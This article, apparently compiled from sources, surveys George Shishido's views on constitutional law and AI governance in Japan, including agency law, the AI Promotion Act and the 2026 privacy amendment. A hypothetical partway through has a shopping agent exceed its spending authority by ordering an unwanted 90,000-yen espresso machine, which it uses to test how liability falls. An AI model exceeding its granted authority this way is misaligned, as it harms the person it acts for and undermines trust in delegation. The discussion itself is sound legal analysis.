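# George Shishido on constitutional law and AI governance in Japan

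## George Shishido's work and constitutional ideas about AI

George Shishido (宍戸常寿) is a professor of constitutional and information law at the University of Tokyo who advises the Japanese government on AI, data and online platforms. Much of Shishido's thinking about AI concerns the legal question of which person is responsible when a machine does something that matters to somebody. Shishido's given name, 常寿, is read "Jōji", and the official staff page, the University of Tokyo's *SHISHIDO George*, spells it "George". "Joji" and "Jyouji" are other spellings of the same name, but "Tsunehisa", as in Dentsu-ho's *Shishido Tsunehisa*, is a machine translation error.

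Shishido entered the University of Tokyo in 1993 and passed the bar exam in 1995, while still a student. According to the University of Tokyo's November 2017 interview *Never Forget the Why*, he could not decide between research and legal practice at graduation, and praise for a thesis he wrote as a research assistant settled the matter. He taught at Tokyo Metropolitan University and then at Hitotsubashi University before returning to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2010. He was a visiting researcher at Berkeley's law school from 2012 to 2013 and has been a full professor since 2013. His books on the Constitution include a study of constitutional adjudication and a guide to constitutional interpretation.

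Shishido's move into information law was closely connected to his view of the Constitution, which he described in the interview as infrastructure for running a society democratically. The Constitution works only if people can find out what is happening in politics, speak freely and form opinions on that basis, so information law partly determines how well it works. He also said that when someone proposes a new law for a new technology, he first asks what existing law already covers, what has really changed, and where existing law falls short.

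A profile published in March 2024 lists him as a member of the council on religious corporations and the council that draws House of Representatives electoral districts, and as chair of two Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) study groups, one on platform services and one on the soundness of information online. By October 2023 he was also a member of the Local Government System Research Council and of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, a Cabinet-level body. In August 2024 he wrote an opinion in the debate that led to the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's statute on AI research, development and use.

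Shishido has said that colleagues on the local government council treat him as the digital person who has come to wreck local autonomy with AI, while those on the digital reform council see him as the local government person and expect him to slow reform down.

### The books of 2018 and 2020

Shishido's first book on AI, *Robot / AI to Ho* ("Robots, AI and Law", ロボット・AIと法), came out in April 2018, when most Japanese lawyers were new to the subject (Yanaga and Shishido, 2018). In it, thirteen jurists each asked whether the existing rules in their own branch of law still worked. The chapters cover subjects from administrative regulation and contracts to self-driving cars, surgical robots, criminal justice and autonomous weapons. Shishido wrote the opening chapter, on policy in Japan, and in it left open whether "robot and AI law" should be a separate field. He wrote that this dispute depends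 on deeper disagreements about what legal scholarship is for and how much continuity it should keep with its past (Shishido, Kudō et al., 2018).

The second book grew out of roundtables that the law journal *Ronkyū Jurisuto* ran for two years from the spring of 2018. Shishido chaired them, and invited specialists joined as guests. The regular members were the legal philosopher Takehiro Ooya, the legal scholar Soichiro Kozuka, and Ichiro Sato of the National Institute of Informatics, whose role was to explain the technology. Shishido, Ooya and colleagues (2020) published the results that August as *AI to Shakai to Ho* (*AIと社会と法*, "AI, Society and Law"). Its subtitle and central question is whether a paradigm shift is taking place. The book has ten chapters, with topics including data trading, smart contracts, medical support, the liability of professionals, copyright, the replacement of labour,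 cybersecurity and fakes. The last chapter returns to the question in the subtitle.

In a short 2021 account of the book, Shishido argues that AI affects every area of law, including civil, criminal, competition and labour law as well as more obvious areas such as privacy and copyright. He also argues that however far AI surpasses humans at learning and reasoning, the values that human societies prize, such as freedom and fairness, must continue to hold as long as AI remains a "tool" of humans. On this view, lawyers have to renew their discipline to preserve its values. The argument depends on AI remaining a tool, an assumption that Shishido did not defend in 2021 but came closer to defending in 2023.

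### Respect for the individual and two senses of "person"

For a Japanese constitutional lawyer, the value at stake is set out in Article 13 of the Constitution. Its first sentence reads, in the official English translation, "All of the people shall be respected as individuals." The second makes the people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness the supreme consideration in legislation and government, so long as it does not interfere with the public welfare. Japanese courts and scholars have interpreted the article as providing protections it does not list, including privacy.

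In the 2018 book, the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto divided the principle of respect for the individual into four layers and looked closely at how AI challenges two of them. One concerns the individual against the group. A bank or employer that uses a scoring system judges an applicant by how other people in the same statistical segment behaved, and by a past that the applicant may have left behind. The other concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Ooya went further in the neighbouring chapter, arguing that law has relied on a chain from will to act to responsibility, and that this chain is a fiction which AI makes harder to maintain. Shishido introduced the two chapters and invited readers to compare them on how to keep the old picture of the individual while knowing that it is a fiction.

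He took up the same problem in his own terms on 18 October 2023, in a panel discussion at the University of Tokyo. The other speakers were Kim Hang, a historian of political thought at Yonsei University in Seoul; Fujio Toriumi, a computational social scientist; and the philosopher Takahiro Nakajima, who moderated. The booklet of the discussion is *座談会「AIと法」* ("Roundtable: AI and Law") (Kim, Shishido and colleagues, 2023). Nakajima had said it was pointless to argue over whether AI has personality, since everything depends on the relation people set up with it. Shishido replied with an account of *jinkaku* (人格), the Japanese word for legal personality.

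Lawyers use *jinkaku* in two senses. In the first, it is the standing to be a party to a legal relation. Every right or duty runs between two parties, and each must have *jinkaku*, whether it is a human being, a company or a foundation. In the second, it is what the law protects in a living being. Shishido said that a creature of flesh and blood, which bleeds when cut, is behind the "personality rights" that Japanese lawyers speak of when they deal with privacy, reputation or the position of sexual minorities.

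Nineteenth-century Western jurists, drawing on the Enlightenment, used the same word for both senses and assumed that the rational party to a contract was also the body that could be hurt. According to Shishido, the two senses have since separated completely, through two world wars and the disorders that followed, including fake news today. This separation preceded the arrival of AI. Lawyers could try to reunite the two senses with AI included, let them separate further, or rethink the whole arrangement. Shishido did not choose among the three.

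A company has standing in the first sense, since it can own land and sue, but it cannot suffer. Giving an AI system the same standing would therefore not commit anyone to thinking that it can suffer. In *AGI と社会と人類と* ("AGI, Society and Humanity"), Ooya draws a similar line for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He separates essential personhood, which a being has by right, from instrumental personhood, which lawmakers grant because the results are good. He adds that a networked AGI may have no clear boundary between one individual and the next, a difficulty that the comparison with companies hides. If nobody can count the individuals, they are not much use as endpoints.

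### AI as a tool, and the old law of agency

At the panel, Shishido suggested that the law could classify AI as a tool, without giving it any standing, so that a human is always responsible for its use. The law should make clear whether that responsibility falls on the developer, a company that uses the system, an individual user or an employee. As a model he pointed to agency, the very old institution by which one person acts through another. People already use other people as agents and could be said to use AI and algorithms in the same way, so lawyers could extend agency law to cover AI. He offered this as one example of making a breakthrough by extending what society already has, the method he had described in 2017.

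The view of AI as a tool also bears on who gets credit for its output. In a discussion of who owns a work made with generative AI, Shishido reported a common answer, that the rights belong to the human. According to this answer, the system produces many results, most of them poor, and the human's originality lies in picking the good one.

He was already familiar with the idea of extending agency. In a chapter of the 2018 book, Makiko Kimura traces how contract law adapted to vending machines, then to computers on closed networks, then to the open internet, and examines whether computers could be agents under American and German law. Ooya also gave a talk on agency that year, *自律・代理・信頼* ("Autonomy, Agency, Trust"; Ooya 2018), whose subtitle describes its theme as institutions for dividing authority and responsibility. His opening example was Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels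 who solves his employer's problems better than the employer could.

An ordinary case can test the proposal, though Shishido did not work through one. Suppose a woman tells a software agent to keep her house stocked with coffee for up to 5,000 yen a month, and gives it her card details. The agent orders a 90,000-yen espresso machine that she does not want, and the seller wants to be paid.

If the software is a tool like a pen, the order is hers. She can try to cancel it for mistake under Article 95 of the Civil Code, though gross negligence would normally prevent this. But treating the software as a tool fits the facts poorly, because she never had any intention about espresso machines. The civil-law scholar Taro Suizu described the general problem in 企画趣旨 ("Aims of the Special Issue") (Suizu 2022), an introduction to a set of articles on AI and civil law. Earlier systems carried out people's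 decisions, whereas current AI, having learned from masses of data, is said to make decisions itself, and the Civil Code is built around persons and their acts.

Agency law works better here because it has a rule for agents who exceed their authority. An agent acting within their authority binds the principal, but one who exceeds it does so only if the principal later approves the deal or the other party had good reason to believe the agent had authority (Articles 99, 110 and 113). The espresso machine order exceeded the software's authority. However, it came from the woman's own account and the seller could not see the monthly limit, so a court that applied these rules by analogy might well hold her to the contract. If the software had ordered four hundred machines, the seller's belief would seem much less reasonable, and the contract would probably not bind the woman.

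Deciding who pays is harder. If the contract binds the owner, she pays the seller and may then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the software. If it does not, Article 117 gives the seller a claim against the unauthorised agent personally, for performance or damages. The analogy with an agent fails here because the software owns nothing and has no *jinkaku* in the first sense, so the seller has no one to claim against. Someone else has to be liable, and Shishido lists the developer, company, user and employee without ranking them. It seems fair to charge the supplier if the software ignored a clear limit and the owner if her instructions were careless, but that is ordinary reasoning about fault rather than agency law.

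Others have looked for ways to fill the gap. *AI（人工知能）の私法上の法的性質についての一考察* (四方 2023), a research note on AI in private law, discusses the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to trade with. Creditors could claim against the fund although the slave had no legal standing. A modern version would be a deposit or insurance policy attached to the software. The note also discusses a Tokyo District Court judgment of December 2009 on a mistaken share order. A trader at Mizuho Securities had meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each, and a defect in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's system then blocked the cancellation. The court ordered the exchange to pay Mizuho about 10.7 billion yen, part of its loss. The error was human, so the case is only a partial guide to AI, but it shows a court dividing a loss between the user and the operator of a system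 without asking whether the system was a person.

An agent also has duties to the principal, and the panel disagreed about whether AI could have them. Kim argued that clients and patients entrust themselves to a lawyer or doctor in a way that requires a person. Shishido was less sure. He said that some people would rather show an embarrassing symptom to a machine, and that trusting a system to work may be different from a fiduciary relationship, the bond between a professional and someone who relies on that professional's loyalty. He allowed that some area may remain in which only a human will do, but doubted that it corresponds to the work of today's professions.

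### Kim Hang's objection

Kim objected mainly to the idea of a tool itself. He drew on the philosopher Koichiro Kokubun's work on the "middle voice", a verb form in ancient Greek and Sanskrit that is neither active nor passive. Kim said that liberal societies picture human relations as a game of catch, in which one person throws, another receives, and each is responsible for a separate act. In the middle voice, relations are more like a tug-of-war, in which one side has to move when the other does. Nobody can say whether the rope shifted because one side was weak or the other strong, so responsibility becomes a question about everyone on the rope. In his view, treating AI as a tool, a convenience that somebody uses, goes back to the picture of a game of catch.

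Shishido agreed immediately, and gave a fuller reply after Kim described online second-hand markets, where an algorithm connects strangers and sellers write about what an object has meant to them. Shishido said that before the modern period, law in both Japan and Europe often worked in this way. A mountain had a lord, but villagers could gather firewood there when they needed it. Rights overlapped, and people held shares and positions that varied with the occasion, more like members of a partnership than self-contained individuals. In his account, modern law reduced these arrangements to relations between pairs because societies couldn't process anything more complicated. With AI, they might be able to make the whole web of relations visible, including attachments that have no price, and govern it without breaking it into pairs.

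This is a large concession, because if the individualism of modern law was a way of getting by with less information, the tool model has little support beyond history and convenience. Shishido did not withdraw the proposal, however, and the example of the unwanted espresso machine suggests why lawyers may want to keep it. The seller still needs a name to put on the invoice, even if a court later divides the loss among the people connected to the purchase. Neither speaker raised the problem of privacy. A system that could see every attachment between people would hold much of the information that privacy law exists to keep from view, so it could serve *jinkaku* as relationship while harming *jinkaku* as dignity.

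### Democratic values after the Hiroshima summit

Shishido had said earlier in the panel that lawyers alone cannot settle what it means for responsibility to belong to a person. Answering that question also requires philosophers, engineers and the public's sense of right and wrong, and Japan has no forum that brings them together. The Constitution matters in the meantime because it records how governments and companies have managed human societies while such questions remained open.

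He read the May 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima in that light. The leaders declared that new technologies, including AI, should be developed in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Shishido called this partly realpolitik, since liberal democracies facing China and Russia had to say that they were different, and added that they have little besides these values to rely on. He also saw the values as open to revision. The welfare state and data privacy both entered the democratic tradition late, in response to new conditions, and AI may prompt further changes. Asked about old and new learning, he said he would rather use AI to provoke change and improve democracy and the rule of law than wait for Japan to complete the modern model first.

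The Japanese government had placed itself between American developers and European regulators to have a say in the rules, and Shishido did not know whether that would work. He thought Japanese negotiators would persuade neither side unless they could point to AI that people in Japan had built and used, and to specific risks that had called for specific rules.

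## Binding law, guidelines and the 2025 AI Promotion Act

Japan was trying to shape international AI rules well before Hiroshima. At a meeting of G7 information ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, the Japanese communications minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development. That October, MIC set up the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議). The conference produced draft guidelines for developers in July 2017 and guidelines for the use of AI in August 2019, according to 上河辺 (2023), *AIに関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成AIのインパクト* ("International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI"). Both are soft law, meaning they steer conduct without legal penalties. The reason given in the 2017 draft is that AI was still developing, so international guidelines should not aim to introduce regulation.

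Shishido was deputy chair of the conference's subcommittee on development principles. In slides for a public forum in March 2017, he argued that governments regulate within borders, while AI's benefits and risks cross them immediately through the internet. He was also concerned that a system might keep learning from users' data after leaving its developer and behave in ways the developer did not foresee, so users might have to take care as well. He proposed "non-binding but effective" principles for the use of AI, alongside those for its development. As one possible method, he listed reducing or waiving the liability of users who had kept to the developer's terms or bought "AI insurance". He did not specify in the slides who would then compensate a victim whose losses the insurance did not cover.

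He was later an ordinary member of the conference, according to an undated member list, but he is not on the lists of December 2024 or March 2025. In April 2024, MIC and the economy ministry merged the conference's two sets of guidelines with a third, on governance, into the AI Guidelines for Business, according to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) ("AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0: Outline").

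### Between the United States and Europe

At the 2023 panel, Shishido explained why Japan's approach fell between those of the European Union and the United States. The EU had mostly consumed internet services built by American companies, and it behaved like a consumer protection authority. He compared its data protection regulation, the GDPR, to a civil and criminal code for Europe's digital space. The EU was then extending this approach to AI, with bans on some systems and duties for high-risk ones. The United States had the developers, and the White House had gathered them to make commitments on transparency and security. Japan had good researchers and companies that wanted to be among the winners, but also a public that wanted protection. He admitted that its government had long tried to satisfy both sides and had not fully adopted either approach.

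Toriumi conceded that Japan still lacked the home-grown AI that Shishido thought its negotiators needed. He said that companies from his own laboratory were building large language models, but that they were following others.

In the same discussion, recorded by Kim and colleagues, Shishido compared legal restrictions to a brake. Europe had a firm brake and was also building an accelerator, "data spaces" where trusted researchers could use large amounts of data. Japan had fitted a weak brake to avoid inconveniencing anyone, but it was unstable because someone could still press it hard, and the legal accelerator was incomplete. A company in Japan therefore has few formal restrictions but still can't be sure what it may do.

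### The opinion of August 2024

By the summer of 2024 the government was deciding whether guidelines were enough to govern AI. On 2 August Prime Minister Fumio Kishida set out four principles for AI legislation, reproduced in slides by the legal scholar Fumiko Kudō. The first was to balance safety and innovation, with guidelines as the base and stronger measures for greater risks. The others were flexibility, international compatibility, and proper purchase and use of AI by the state. The AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会), an expert group at the Cabinet Office, was responsible for working out the details.

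Shishido presented his views to the group on 23 August in five slides, *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* ("Opinion on 'AI Risks' and the Institutional Response"). He was presumably an invited expert, since he is not on the group's member list for its September meeting. He is also absent from the attendance lists in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of a joint meeting with the government's AI Strategy Council.

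He began by separating problems peculiar to AI from those that arise when people build it into social life, and from old social problems that it merely exposes. He then sorted the risks by technology:

- **AI in general:** unpredictability, whether humans can control it, transparency, and problems that come with the data.
- **Foundation models**, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks: misuse, because they suit so many purposes, and monopoly and fairness.
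- **Generative AI:** easy use by all kinds of people, false information, and changes in how people communicate, think and learn.

He added a danger that follows from his constitutional work, that the use of AI may erode respect for the individual without anyone noticing. Human control appears only as an entry in the list. The slides do not discuss what a developer should do when a system disregards its instructions, or who should be able to shut it down.

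Shishido wanted a suitable combination of soft law and hard law, which authorities and courts can enforce, rather than a choice between them. The lawyer Atsushi Okada had already called the either-or debate unproductive in a May 2023 paper for the AI Strategy Council, so this position was not new in government circles. Shishido's advice on where the binding rules should go was more distinctive.

He doubted that one comprehensive "AI law" would work. Japanese organisations had not yet used AI enough to find and deal with its problems, so legislators would almost inevitably regulate too much or too little. He suggested imagining a concrete situation in which harm could occur, then dividing duties among the developer, the provider and the user so that they could cooperate. Where AI serves a particular purpose, ministries could add AI rules to the existing law of that field. Separate rules would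 cover risks that recur across fields because of the underlying models. Officials would keep checking, field by field, whether the combined rules were too strict or too weak.

The duties differ for each party:

- **Developers** deal with the risks of development and obey the law. They also disclose and explain enough for providers and users to meet their own obligations.
- **Providers** identify, assess and handle the risks of the service they offer. For general-purpose AI systems and digital platforms, Shishido thought regulation such as AI audits necessary, to deal with systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads well beyond a single service.
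- **Users** are too varied for one detailed code. The principle is that people should use AI responsibly towards other people. The government should spell out what that means and, in some cases, consider changes to civil and criminal liability.
- **Government** balances promotion with regulation, follows principles for its own use of AI, and builds the expertise and organisation to oversee the rest.

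He also argued that whether binding law harms innovation depends on its content and how officials apply it, and that unclear or unsuitable soft law can itself create instability and hold innovation back. The slides offer no case to support this, but it is easy to see how it could happen. A cautious company may drop a product because it doesn't know whether a court would treat a guideline as the standard of reasonable care. Clear guidelines would also reduce this problem, so the argument is really against vagueness in either kind of law.

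Shishido put even more weight on having an organisation that could apply the rules. Lawyers had already noticed the copyright and privacy questions about training AI, but using AI also raises questions of civil, criminal, procedural and administrative law. These belong to different ministries, and he wanted a central body to sort them out. His preference for spreading AI rules across existing statutes makes such a body more necessary, since without one there could be problems that no ministry handles.

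### A hiring tool under this scheme

Hiring is a useful example, though the slides don't include a worked one. Suppose an AI company trains a foundation model. A software firm uses it to build a product that ranks job applications, and tunes the product on a supermarket chain's past hiring decisions. The chain's managers had rarely hired anyone with a career gap. A woman who spent six years raising children therefore gets a low rank, and no manager opens her application. A 2024 lecture printed in *NIBEN Frontier*, a Tokyo bar association's magazine, describes the same mechanism in lending, where AI trained on prejudiced loan decisions repeats the prejudice.

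Under Shishido's scheme, the AI company would tell the software firm how it had tested the model and where the model judged people unreliably. The software firm, as provider, would look for the problem before selling the product. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career gap, and correct the ranking or warn its customer. The supermarket chain, as user, would owe the applicant responsible use, which might mean having a manager read a sample of the low-ranked applications and being able to explain a rejection.

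The labour ministry would also have work to do. Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act bans sex discrimination in recruitment, but its rules on indirect discrimination cover only a short list of criteria, such as height and willingness to relocate, and career gaps are not among them. Adding career gaps would help applicants whether a manager or a machine screened their applications, which is a good argument for amending the law that already governs a field before writing a law about AI.

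The case for audits is stronger if most large employers buy tools built on the same model. The woman could then be rejected everywhere she applies for the same reason, and no single employer would see the pattern. The bar association lecture uses the term "virtual slum" for the same problem in lending. An auditor with access to the model, or to results from many employers, would be more likely to find the pattern.

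The scheme does less for the woman herself. She probably doesn't know that software ranked her, and the slides don't expressly require anyone to tell her, although "responsible" use could include telling her. If she found out, each of the three companies could blame another. Shishido assigned their duties in advance but only raised the possibility of new liability rules.

### What the AI Promotion Act does

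The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. A December 2024 outline of the bill gives its priorities: keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making Japanese industry more competitive, supporting AI from basic research through to everyday use, ensuring that people develop and use it transparently and properly, and taking a leading part in international cooperation. The Act assigns responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions, businesses and the public. Businesses must cooperate with government measures.

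The Act places most of its firm obligations on the government, which must adopt an AI Basic Plan and draw up guidelines in line with international norms. The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes all ministers and is led by the prime minister. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and it can give businesses guidance and advice based on its findings.

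The Act contains no fines or other penalties for companies that disregard this advice. It does not ban any kind of AI system, require a licence, or let officials order a product off the market. Other statutes still apply, so a company that breaks employment or privacy law is equally liable whether or not it used AI. In the hiring case, officials could investigate and advise all three companies, but the woman would still have to rely on employment law or sue for damages.

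| Issue | Shishido's opinion, August 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Binding rules and guidelines together; doubts about a single "AI law" | A single framework law that relies on guidelines and existing statutes |
| Division of duties | Separate duties for developers, providers and users | One broad category for businesses that develop, offer or use AI products |
| Systemic risk | Regulation such as audits for general-purpose AI and platforms | No audit duty; government study and advice |
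| Liability | Possible civil and criminal rules for users | No new rules |
| Coordination | A central body for the whole government | The AI Strategic Headquarters |
| Revision | Continual checks in each field | A Basic Plan that the government can revise |
| International basis | Explicit commitment to the G7 Hiroshima communiqué | Guidelines in line with international norms |

The Act most resembles the opinion in how it handles coordination. It also avoids the overly detailed regulation that Shishido feared most, because it hardly regulates AI systems at all. But his alternative to a comprehensive law included binding rules within each field and mandatory audits for the most widely used systems, which the Act leaves to later legislation. If ministries do not amend their own laws, Japan will have the central body he wanted but few new rules for it to coordinate.

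### The arguments for and against a law without penalties

Supporters of the Act can borrow Shishido's argument about inexperience and say that officials who know little about how companies use AI will write poor rules, and that Article 16 lets them learn before they regulate. At the February 2025 joint meeting that approved the interim report behind the bill, several members praised the plan as flexible, and one supported it on behalf of business. The government had received 4,557 public comments. Individuals wrote mostly about false information and regulation, while companies and associations asked the government to avoid excessive investigations and certification schemes.

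Advice works best on companies that want to stay on good terms with Japanese ministries. Its main weakness is that a foreign developer with few staff in Japan has less reason to listen. The upper house committee that examined the bill recognised this in its resolution of 27 May 2025, which asked the government to consider effective measures for foreign companies and for businesses that do not follow guidance. The committee also asked for regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle, but told officials to avoid heavy burdens and excessive demands for disclosure. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind the government as a statute would.

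There is also some evidence that Japanese businesses would accept more regulation. The legal scholar Ryo Ogawa interviewed companies and surveyed citizens about AI regulation for a University of Tokyo working paper of November 2024. Both groups broadly accepted stricter rules for higher risks. It is harder to agree on which systems are high-risk, but the finding weakens the claim that industry would generally resist binding rules. One member at the February meeting went further and argued that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation.

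### Agile governance and the proposals of 2026

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, four days after the AI Strategic Headquarters issued its guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. By the following summer the government had drafted a second plan. In the draft, it attributes the quick revision to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, and warns of blurred responsibility, chains of malfunctions and autonomous cyberattacks.

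The draft proposes "responsible agile governance". In agile governance, the government, companies and users set goals, try out rules, and keep revising them in light of the results. The draft combines legal measures with technical controls and better management inside organisations. It includes promises to use Article 16 faster, constantly review the Act itself, greatly strengthen the AI Safety Institute so it can test models, and keep studying who is liable when AI causes harm. It also develops the idea of human control further than Shishido's slides did. A note describes three arrangements: a person takes part in each task, supervises a process that AI carries out, or stays in charge of the decisions and uses AI as a tool. The draft presents these as ideas under discussion and does not say which should apply where.

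In July 2026, Shishido responded to the government's plans in *第14回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見* ("Opinion at the 14th Meeting of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council") (Shishido, 2026). He noted that agile governance had been a principle of Japanese digital policy since 2021, and called for the government, companies and public bodies to practise it more thoroughly. His example was self-driving cars, for which the government planned faster and more effective accident investigation at the Japan Transport Safety Board. He wanted officials to apply the lessons in other fields, and to consider reforming regulation, sanctions and liability together so that organisations become better at governing AI.

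He did not explain in that short text why the three belong together, but accident investigation suggests a reason. An engineer who knows why a car failed to see a pedestrian may stay silent if the answer could lead to prosecution. Without that answer, the regulator cannot correct the rule and the victim's family cannot easily prove its claim. Lighter sanctions for companies that disclose what happened might bring out the facts. But lighter sanctions alone could look like a favour to industry, so the family would also need a reliable way to get compensation, perhaps through insurance or liability without proof of fault. His 2017 suggestion about insured users linked liability to conduct in a similar way. Shishido also belongs to an economy ministry study group on civil liability in the use of AI, whose members include civil-law scholars, practising lawyers and an AI researcher.

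The draft plan names "AI governance specialists" among the kinds of worker Japan needs, and defines them as those who create and run the rules and systems for safe, trustworthy AI. Shishido strongly approved. He also proposed that the Digital Agency help train these specialists, partly by retraining people already in work, and become a platform for collecting their knowledge and sharing it in Japan and abroad. Japanese negotiators would then have more of the practical experience he had found missing in 2023.

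## Personal data for AI and the government's own use of AI

Shishido wanted Japan to gain practical experience with AI. That requires data, and much of the most useful data is about people. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information generally requires a company to get a person's consent before passing their data to another company. A company generally needs consent even to acquire sensitive data, such as a person's beliefs, medical history or criminal record. At the 2023 panel, Shishido called the country's data rules a weak and unstable brake. Over the next three years he wrote short opinions on data for the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council (the Reform Council), and he came to support an amendment that relaxes the consent rule for AI development.

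### From brake and accelerator to rules that fit together

Shishido (2024), in *第5回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見* ("Opinion at the 5th Meeting of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council"), called in April for a standing forum on data. The forum would consider who should benefit from data of all kinds, including non-personal data, and how to circulate data for the public good. Citizens, companies, local governments and researchers would give their views in public, and the forum would coordinate the ministries.

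By November the government had decided to draw up a basic policy on data use. Shishido (2024) welcomed this in *第8回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見*, his opinion for the eighth meeting. He warned officials not to make AI policy and data policy separately, because the problems in the two areas were merging. He also observed that companies were in theory free to use data outside the laws that protect information, yet had done little with it. He wanted the government to find out why and, if necessary, to write rules that actively promote data use. He noted that the EU had set up a system for using medical data that was consistent with the GDPR.

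A government study group that included Shishido finished the basic policy after eleven meetings. In *第11回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見*, Shishido (2025) wrote in June that the measures to encourage data use and the revision of the personal data law were starting to work together, rather than against each other like an accelerator and a brake. On this view, stronger privacy need not reduce the use of data, because a company that handles data well can persuade people to let it use more. Shishido had made a similar point at a University of Tokyo symposium on data governance in January 2022, where he urged companies to treat good data governance as an investment, not a cost.

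He applied the same thinking to a plan for businesses to use data held by the state. According to the January minutes of the データ利活用制度・システム検討会 (2026), the study group on data use, he asked the Digital Agency to connect its guidelines for such projects with the government's AI guidelines. He expected companies to adopt them as a standard even when they dealt only with each other.

That spring the government sent the Diet a bill on state-held data and another to amend the personal data law. Shishido (2026), in *第13回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見*, welcomed both in April and hoped they would pass early. He also asked the government to produce the detailed regulations and guidelines quickly, which mattered because the second bill left much to them.

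### The statistical-use exception

The upper house enacted the amendment on 10 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The Communist Party newspaper *Akahata* lists the Liberal Democratic Party, Nippon Ishin and the Democratic Party for the People among those in favour. The Communist Party voted against it. The government promulgated the amendment as Act No. 56 of 2026 on 17 July and has up to two years from that date to bring it into force.

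Its most disputed part is the statistical-use exception (統計作成特例). The secretary-general of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator, explained the reasoning to the study group in January. A company's analysis of data in bulk to find general tendencies poses less danger to any one person than its use of data to sell to that person or judge them. AI development qualifies as statistical work, and so falls under the exception, if the finished model no longer corresponds to particular individuals.

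The exception lets companies share personal data, including sensitive data, without consent, and collect sensitive facts that are already public. The second permission mainly helps developers who gather text from the web, since even careful filtering misses some sensitive facts. The amendment also widens an existing exception for data held by public bodies.

In slides of 1 October 2026, the Personal Information Protection Commission set out the conditions for sharing:

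1. The provider and the recipient publish their names and a description of the work.
2. They agree in writing that the recipient will use the data only for that work.
3. The provider leaves out high-risk data that the work does not need, unless removing it is technically difficult.
4. The recipient keeps the data secure, prevents anyone from reconstructing the originals, and deletes what it no longer needs.
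5. The recipient does not use the data for anything else or pass it on outside the rules.

The Commission was still drafting the regulations that will define which kinds of AI development qualify and what companies must publish.

Japan does not require a regulator to approve a project in advance. South Korea took a stricter course in August 2026, according to a comparison on the MenuMenu company blog. Its new exception applies only if developers cannot manage with pseudonymised or anonymous data, the project meets a public or social need, and the Korean regulator has approved it. Japan relies instead on public notices, which the secretary-general expected to make companies accountable. The notices can only do this if people read them. Both houses of the Diet seem to have recognised this problem, since their resolutions asked the Commission to track the projects and publish information about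 them itself.

The amendment does give the Commission more power. In a BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), the administrative-law scholar Katsuya Uga said that the old conditions for issuing orders were so strict that the Commission had issued only one emergency order in twenty years. The new law loosens those conditions and introduces administrative fines. However, the government dropped plans to fine companies whose poor security lets intruders in and to let consumer groups sue over misuse of data. A patient who suspects misuse therefore depends heavily on the Commission.

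The Japan Medical Association called the exception "extremely dangerous", the magazine *FACTA* reported in July 2026. Expert witnesses voiced opposition and concern at an upper house hearing in June, according to *Akahata*. The newspaper itself objected mainly that companies could receive medical histories and criminal records together with real names and addresses. Lawmakers disagreed about how broad the exception should be. In its resolution, the lower house asked the government not to interpret "statistical work" narrowly, while the upper house asked only for a proper interpretation. The upper house also wanted officials to weigh the risk that a model could identify people or infer sensitive facts about them, and to clarify how the exception fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality.

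### Shishido's reply, and a hospital's records

Shishido answered the critics in point 1 of his July 2026 opinion, three days before the bill passed. He wrote that a considerable number of the objections were less about the new rules on sharing than about how developers train AI on the data afterwards and whether people then use the AI properly. He concluded that the government should identify risks across the whole cycle, from acquiring data to training, output and retraining, and impose effective rules at suitable "control points", which he did not list.

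Suppose a hospital gives a software company 40,000 lung scans with the matching medical records, and the company trains a model to detect early cancer. Other hospitals then buy the model.

| Stage | Existing or new rules | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The hospital specifies why it collects patients' data | Patients expect treatment and never think of product development |
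| Sharing | The hospital and the company publish the project and sign an agreement | Few patients see the notice, and doctors are unsure what confidentiality allows |
| Training | The company uses the records only for this work and protects them | The model memorises unusual cases, and someone extracts them |
| Diagnosis | Privacy law covers the new patient's scan, and medical device law covers diagnostic software | The model misses cancers in groups with few records in the training data |
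| Retraining | The company needs consent or another legal basis for new records | Earlier wrong diagnoses enter the new training data |

Suppose an insurer buys the model, runs it on scans that applicants submit, and charges some of them more. The software company has kept every promise and no record has leaked. Training the model counted as statistical work, but the insurer is now using it to judge individuals, which the Commission's secretary-general had contrasted with statistics. The insurer needs a legal basis for handling the scans, but people who want insurance will probably consent. Shishido's reply is convincing here, because a rule about which medical predictions insurers may use would protect applicants better than a rule about sharing the original records.

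It does less to answer the doctors. A patient with a psychiatric illness may tell a doctor less if the hospital can pass on the record without asking, and no rule about the finished model would change that. Timing is also a problem, because the Diet has already relaxed the rule on sharing, while the AI Promotion Act contains no penalties for misusing a trained model. Unless ministries add rules in fields such as insurance, the later control points will depend largely on guidelines.

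### Privacy and "freedom through data"

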